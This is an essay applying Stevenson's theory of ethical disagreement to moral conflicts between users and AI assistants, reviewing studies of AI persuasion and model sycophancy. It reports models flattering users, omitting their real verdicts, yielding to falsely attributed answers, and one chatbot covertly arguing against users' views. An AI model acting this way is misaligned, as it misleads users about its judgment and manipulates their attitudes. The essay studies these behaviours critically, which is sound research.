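According to Lederman and Mahowald, interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it does. Lederman and Mahowald point out that, on this view, very simple creatures can have attitudes, and having them doesn't require consciousness.

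That may be too generous. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, mostly turned people's statements into questions. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that ELIZA could then be said to have something like a desire to know more about the people it talked to. Its author feels that the difference between ELIZA and a modern model is more than a matter of degree.

Nora could tell them apart by changing the circumstances and watching the response, as an onlooker could with Stevenson's chess expert.

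1. She tells the assistant that the new employer already knows about the dismissal and has asked for a letter that leaves it out. If the assistant opposes deception, it should now be willing to leave it out, since nobody would be deceived.
2. She asks for the original letter without using words like "hide" or "mislead". If the assistant opposes deception, it should still object, provided it can tell that the letter would deceive someone.
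3. She gives it a different task with the same feature, such as filling in a form that asks why Leo left. It should object here as well.

An assistant that passed all three tests would be responding to the deception and not just to the wording. ELIZA would fail immediately, because it couldn't connect what people told it with anything else it did. A model might pass the first test but fail the second. Nora would then have found a much narrower disposition than the model's objection suggested.

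Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Some research has found internal states that help to produce models' choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, recorded activity inside two models and found a pattern that predicted which of two tasks each would choose. In one of them, Gemma-3-27B, they could change the choice by strengthening or weakening the pattern. This is some evidence that there is more behind the model's choices than the sentence it writes, but it isn't evidence of an attitude to deception, since the choices were between tasks.

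The reply from dispositions does not establish that the assistant has a moral attitude, because nothing in these studies shows that a model feels the guilt or indignation that Stevenson associated with "peculiarly moral" attitudes. Nora and the assistant could still disagree in attitude in Stevenson's broad sense, as his two diners do, even if it is uncertain whether the assistant has a moral attitude in the narrower sense. Stevenson used "ethical" broadly enough that he could count the assistant's attitude as ethical. Someone who thinks moral disapproval has to involve feelings will say that the assistant opposes the letter without thinking it wrong, like the neighbour who would miss the tenant's piano.

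### The model, the character and the developer

If there is an attitude against the letter, someone or something must hold it. The model is an obvious candidate, but one model can take part in thousands of conversations at once and play very different characters in them. Gilg and colleagues prompted models to play several characters, including an evil one with preferences opposite to those of the usual helpful assistant. The internal pattern that predicted the assistant's choices also predicted the evil character's, so the two shared some internal mechanisms but favoured opposite things. If Nora's dispute were with the model as a whole, it would be disposed both for and against the same things, and by Worsnip's test she would have trouble disagreeing with it.

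It seems better to say that Nora disagrees with the character in her conversation. Chalmers reaches a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he argues that people who talk to language models are talking to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He holds that each quasi-agent is tied to the thread of a conversation and its memory, not to the model or the hardware. On this view, if Nora opens a new chat and gets her letter, she has found another party who is willing to help, and nobody has changed their mind.

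This fits the finding that models' trade-offs shift with the task, but it is less natural when characters in separate conversations behave almost identically. In that case, users who talk about "Claude's view" of something may be generalising fairly, as people do when they talk about a profession's view. The tests with Leo's letter would show how far the generalisation holds, but only if Nora ran them in many separate conversations.

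The developer is a candidate too, because it writes down the values it wants its models to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and conduct that Anthropic intends for Claude, and says that it plays a crucial role in training. Its listed authors include several Claude models. A sceptic might conclude that when Claude objects to Nora's letter, the objection is really Anthropic's.

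But where an attitude came from doesn't settle whose it is. Stevenson thought that people pick up most of their attitudes from the community around them, and when a woman who learned honesty from her parents disapproves of a lie, nobody says she is only passing on their disapproval. Whether an attitude is the assistant's own depends on whether the disposition now belongs to the assistant and could differ from what the developer wants.

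A user can disagree with an AI system without disagreeing with its developer, because the system may not behave as the developer intends. When OpenAI tested its models against its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants them to behave, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 and, as Constantin reports, admitted that its models did not yet fully reflect the new version. Suppose a flaw in training leads an assistant to refuse to write any reference for a dismissed worker, even an honest one. Nora would disagree with the assistant and agree with the developer.

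OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants the models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The document says that if models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

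According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the 2026 revision is meant to have models understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that limits this judgement. GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

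Nora's letter is a harder case than the email because the person most likely to suffer from it, the employer, isn't in the conversation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the Spec's value of honesty as concerning what the model itself knows and does. An objection to Nora's lie would therefore rest more naturally on two of the other values, minimising harm and caring about everyone affected, while faithfulness to human intent and respect for her agency are reasons to help her. Mowshowitz remarks that the five values often conflict. The Spec may therefore leave a model to weigh them, and if the model does so consistently, the resulting stance belongs to it at least as much as to OpenAI.

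Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character. This contrast is only weak evidence that Claude would object on its own behalf while GPT would just report a rule, because a developer's stated aims may not match what training produced. A rule can become a settled disposition, as it does in people, and a document about good character can produce a model that has only learned how such a character talks. Nora's three tests apply equally to both models.

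Even if the sceptic is right and the assistant has no attitudes, Nora may still be disagreeing with the people who trained it, just as a tenant may disagree with the landlord who put up a "No smoking" sign, though not with the sign itself. The trainers do have attitudes, and some of them may well be against helping users deceive employers. They have never heard of Leo, so they are in much the same position as MacFarlane's Greeks and Indians. Ridge would count them as disagreeing with Nora if they would honestly advise her to tell the truth. If they would advise her to send the letter, and the assistant refused only because training went slightly wrong, then on the sceptic's view the refusal gets in her way but she is not disagreeing with anyone.

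## Can argument settle a moral conflict between a user and an AI system?

If a user and an AI system have opposed attitudes, either might change. Stevenson thought inquiry could end their disagreement only to the extent that it stems from differing beliefs. Researchers have studied change in both directions, though usually in separate experiments. Those who study users mostly worry that AI systems are too persuasive, while those who study the systems worry that the systems give in too easily.

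A conflict can also end without a reason persuading anyone. Nora might drop her request for a misleading reference because she is tired of arguing, or the assistant might write the reference because she has asked three times. To tell whether argument settled the conflict, we need to know what changed and why.

### How AI systems change people's minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Relative to the control group, ordinary members of the public moved people 4.7 points towards the persuader's side. Elite debaters, four of them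 world champions, moved people 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Agreement with a policy is mostly an attitude in Stevenson's sense, and the AI seems to have changed it largely by offering information. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made it match the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received eight hours of coaching. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

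But making more claims isn't the same as giving better reasons. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. The researchers couldn't tell whether particular claims changed people's minds or whether a long list of points simply made the case look strong. People's opposition was rooted in belief if they changed their minds because they believed the claims, even if some were false, but it may not have been if the length of the list impressed them.

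Evidence matters when the goal is to change a belief. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports conversations between an AI and people who believed conspiracy theories. An AI that gave facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, reduced belief by about 12 points, which was not detectably worse than the standard persuasive version. Only an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did clearly worse.

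Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment measured conduct by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group's, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's instructions were to describe what donations achieve, but participants rated it higher than the canvassers at stirring their emotions and getting them to plan a gift, so the facts may not explain the whole increase.

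Persuasion that changes people's attitudes may not change how they act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), as showing that an AI's effects on attitudes and on conduct can be uncorrelated. They also note that conversations packed with information work well on attitudes but are less effective at getting people to act.

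Most of the change in attitude faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. When the researchers gave the donation group a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect on giving.

These participants had signed up for a discussion, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use, with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved them by 0.36 standard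 deviations, or 21 points. The comparison doesn't show whether facts made the difference, since the second group probably encountered far more arguments of every kind. But it suggests that an AI system won't settle much with a user who never engages with the question.

Even users who do take it up may not argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. In Stevenson's terms, they had no motive to alter the other party's view. This made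 them easier to persuade, but they also tested fewer of their own reasons.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which side the AI argued for. The experiments show how AI-written arguments affect people, whether or not the AI has any attitude of its own.

### Moral advice with and without reasons

There is less evidence that reasons are what persuade people on moral questions. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge so that his body stops a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him. Some saw only the recommendation, and others also saw an argument for it. The researchers told some that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor". The table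 gives the share of each group who then said that pushing him was right.

| Advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT: don't push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor: push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor: don't push | 18% | 19% |

The recommendation had a large effect, but the researchers detected no effect from the argument. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcomed any advice as a way out of a hard choice. If so, they were deferring to the advice rather than agreeing for shared reasons. But participants hadn't stated a view beforehand, so many may have had no firm attitude to overturn. The arguments were also only a few sentences long and came from the ChatGPT of December 2022.

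Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found much the same when people could talk to a model that defended its recommendation. The model was no more persuasive when it gave good reasons than when it gave none, though absurd reasons may have put people off. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), by contrast, an AI's moral recommendations had more influence when it explained them, about as much as pressure from other people. But many of the participants who had seen the explanations mentioned the AI's superior intellect, its access to humanity's ethical norms or its lack of emotional bias, so the reasoning may have influenced them partly as a sign of authority.

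Longer conversations can have effects that last for weeks. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from what would do the most good overall. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed each of them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would do enough good to outweigh the harm, and in the other half it wouldn't. Comparing the two halves let the researchers estimate separately how much a person objected to harm as such and how much they cared about the overall result. The chatbot that argued from rules strengthened people's objection to harm, the other strengthened their concern for results, and both changes were still there two weeks later.

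This experiment is especially relevant to Stevenson because its dilemmas stipulate the facts. If everyone already accepts that an act will save five lives, a chatbot can't persuade them by telling them so. The chatbot seems instead to have changed how much participants cared about particular considerations, which would mean that argument can sometimes resolve a disagreement that isn't rooted in belief. But Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people may doubt the stipulated results, in which case the chatbot could have changed a belief after all. The experiment also included no chatbot that gave verdicts without reasons, so some participants may have deferred to the chatbot's verdict and later repeated answers they remembered.

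In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 participants to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. The average high rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and the average low rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and both changes persisted for two weeks. Extreme ratings often drift towards the middle when people answer again, but the researchers report that this does not explain their result. They measured moral attitudes but not the beliefs behind them. Views on punishment changed less consistently, so some people may have come to think an act less wrong while wanting the same penalty.

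### When a user objects to a system's verdict

AI systems change their moral verdicts too, but not always because of what the user has said about the case. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) discusses moral sycophancy, which is siding with the user in a moral conflict whichever side the user is on. If a model tells each of two quarrelling flatmates that they did nothing wrong, its agreement with either one is no evidence that their reasons changed its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found that four models' verdicts were fairly stable under superficial changes to a story but depended heavily on the point of view from which it was told.

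A model may also leave its verdict out of its reply. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of people's conduct with their replies to those people. When a model had judged someone to be in the wrong, its reply often omitted this. A user who gets no objection may therefore think she has won an argument when the model would still give the opposite verdict if someone else asked.

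In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) studied more closely what makes models change. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm, and had them answer on a scale from 1 to 7. They estimated how likely each model was to give each answer, so they could detect a change in confidence even when the preferred answer stayed the same.

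In the first experiment, the researchers reminded a model of its answer and presented an argument for a different one. The model's average answer moved 30 to 50% of the way towards the new answer when the two were one or two steps apart on the scale, but only 7 to 24% when they were four or more steps apart. Differences in the quality of the arguments explained little of this pattern. People also tend to resist views far from their own, but a distant view may still be correct. The researchers didn't find the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on four of the models with factual questions, though they used only 17.

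In the second experiment, the researchers first told a model, without offering any argument, that it had previously given an answer that it hadn't. GPT-4o came to prefer that answer 91% of the time, compared with 44% when they attributed the answer to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. Newer models adopted answers falsely attributed to them less often, between 12% and 42% of the time. The dilemma stayed the same throughout, so these models were yielding rather than responding to a reason. After a model had switched, the researchers argued for its original answer. Seven of the eight models still preferred the planted answer in 26% to 47% of cases, and the eighth did so in 86%.

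In the third experiment, the researchers had a model discuss each dilemma with three copies of itself, each assigned a position. The two weaker models lost confidence steadily as more of the copies disagreed. The five more capable ones held firm when two of the three disagreed. When all three disagreed, the weaker models gave up their first answer in 91.5% of cases and the more capable ones in 41.5%.

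Wang and Koch point out that closeness, ownership and numbers are not evidence. But standing firm isn't evidence of good judgement either, since a model that resists three opponents may be missing a good argument. To separate yielding to pressure from responding to a reason, researchers could keep the user's insistence the same and change only what she says. Suppose a woman wants help opening letters addressed to her sister, and the assistant objects. She might answer in one of three ways:

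1. "I disagree. Please think again."
2. "I disagree. The envelopes are blue."
3. "I disagree. My sister is abroad and has asked me to open them."

A system that responds to reasons should change its answer only in the third case. It should make the same change if someone mentions the sister's permission without saying which answer they want, and change back if the permission turns out to be invented.

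Researchers can also vary the kind of reason. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), one AI tried to change another's response to a moral problem and was instructed to rely either on information or on appeals to the other's values. Stevenson would count both as giving reasons, but only the first is a direct attempt to change the hearer's beliefs about the facts.

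### A concession or a lasting change

Even a good argument usually changes an AI system's answer only within that conversation. What the user writes becomes part of the text the model works from, but it doesn't alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In a new conversation, the same model starts without the argument unless the product has saved a note of it.

A concession may affect what the system does next in the same session. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), researchers argued with an AI agent about whether an exception to a moral rule was permissible, then gave it another task. They found differences in how it carried out the task, but the moral part of the study covered only two scenarios and one task. The study also does not show whether the agent would have made the same concession the next day.

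Changing a model's general dispositions normally takes more training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested a small model, SmolLM3, at several stages of its training, using posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. At one stage, the model affirmed the poster's perspective or behaviour in about 5% of its answers. This rose to 62% after its developer trained it on example conversations, then fell to 52% after further training on which of two answers is better. No user could cause such a change by arguing. If Nora persuades the assistant today, she may have to persuade it again tomorrow, and it will treat everyone else's requests as it did before.

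### The experiment Stevenson's question calls for

Most of these experiments measure either beliefs or attitudes, and in only one party. To find out how far a moral conflict between a user and an AI system is rooted in belief, researchers would have to measure the beliefs and attitudes of both.

1. Find a proposal that a user favours and a system opposes, or the reverse. Ask each of them separately, using several wordings, and check what the system does as well as what it says.
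2. Ask both parties what they believe about every fact that either of them thinks relevant.
3. Have some pairs exchange evidence. Have others only repeat their positions, and others talk about something unrelated.
4. Measure the beliefs and attitudes again. Put the system's questions in a new conversation that includes the evidence but not the user's opinion, so that it has nobody to please.
5. Look at the pairs whose beliefs now agree, and see whether their attitudes still conflict. Ask the users again some weeks later.

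An invented case shows what the results might look like. Priya wants to read her teenage son's private messages because she fears he is in serious trouble. An assistant opposes this. Suppose that each party's support for reading them is

support = 10*p* − *w*,

where *p* is the probability that he is in trouble and *w* is the weight the party gives to his privacy. A positive result means being for it, and a negative result means being against it. Priya gives privacy a weight of 2 and the assistant gives it 5. At first she puts the probability at 60%, so her support is 6 − 2 = 4. The assistant puts it at 20%, so its support is 2 − 5 = −3. They are 7 points apart.

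They then share their evidence and both arrive at 40%. Priya's support falls to 2 and the assistant's rises to −1. Different beliefs accounted for 4 of the 7 points between them, and the other 3 come from the different weights they give to privacy. Priya still supports reading the messages, and the assistant still opposes it. If the evidence had led them to a different figure, they might have ended up on the same side.

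| Probability both accept | Priya's support | Assistant's support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | −4 | Both against |
| 40% | 2 | −1 | Still opposed |
| 70% | 5 | 2 | Both for |

Priya favours reading the messages if the probability is above 20%, and the assistant favours it only above 50%. Agreeing on the probability would end their conflict if it were below 20% or above 50%, but not if it were in between. A single experiment could therefore show that the conflict persists on the actual evidence, but not that it would persist whatever they learned.

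The researchers would also have to watch for changes in the weights. If Priya accepts 40% and her support drops to 0, she must now be giving privacy a weight of 4. Her new estimate of the danger can't explain that change. The assistant may have drawn her attention to something else about privacy, or she may have deferred to the assistant.

None of the experiments described here measures beliefs and attitudes in both parties. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest. Its 616 participants in the United Kingdom said, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most then spoke with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers told the model to maintain one side, the other, or neither, and never told it to persuade. People moved towards whichever side it maintained, and further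 when that side was pro-feminist. They also moved towards the pro-feminist side when the model had no assigned side.

Frantzi and colleagues also studied the model's half of the conversation, including how it argued, whether it was sycophantic and how far its language converged on the user's. Sycophancy was nearly universal but wasn't associated with changes in opinion, so people's views could move towards the model's position even while it flattered them. But a model can match a user's language without changing its attitude, and in two of the conditions the researchers had fixed the model's position. They also measured the user's opinion with a single question. Someone might answer that feminism has gone too far because of what she believes about women's pay, or because of what she wants for families, and her answer wouldn't show which.

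### How such a conflict can end

Priya's conflict with the assistant could end in many ways, and in several of them neither side persuades the other.

| What happens | Do their attitudes still conflict? |
|---|---|
| Her son's school gives them evidence that he is in danger, and both now favour reading the messages | No, because they share a reason |
| Priya drops the plan because she assumes the assistant knows best | Not while she trusts it |
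| She complains three times, adds nothing new, and the assistant agrees with her | Perhaps not in this conversation, but probably again in the next |
| The assistant helps because the decision is hers, though it still advises against it | Yes |
| They settle on asking her son to show her the messages | Yes, if each would still have preferred something else |
| She reads the messages without the assistant's help | Yes |
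| The developer retrains the assistant so that it no longer objects | Not with the new version, though nobody has answered the old one's objection |

Shared reasons and deference are hard to tell apart because both leave the parties wanting the same thing. One way to distinguish them is to remove a possible basis for the agreement and see whether the agreement lasts. If Priya changed her mind because the assistant told her that teenagers who discover such spying stop confiding in their parents, she should reconsider on learning that this is false. If she was deferring, she may not care about that claim, but she should reconsider on learning that the assistant gives unreliable advice. Researchers can run the same test on a system that has adopted the user's view, withdrawing either the reason or the user's opinion while leaving the other in place.

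A compromise, like arbitration in Stevenson's wage dispute, needs less agreement than either of these. Priya and the assistant could agree that she should talk to her son first without ever agreeing on how much his privacy matters.

Landes and colleagues think that being convinced by an AI's reasons can help people grow morally and intellectually, while deferring to it can prevent or even reverse that growth. Stevenson's distinction suggests that it also matters what people defer about. If the assistant has a good record of judging when teenagers are in danger, Priya may reasonably accept its estimate of the danger without following every step of its reasoning. She has less reason to defer to it on how much weight to give her son's privacy, because a good record on the facts doesn't make its judgment about that weight better than hers.
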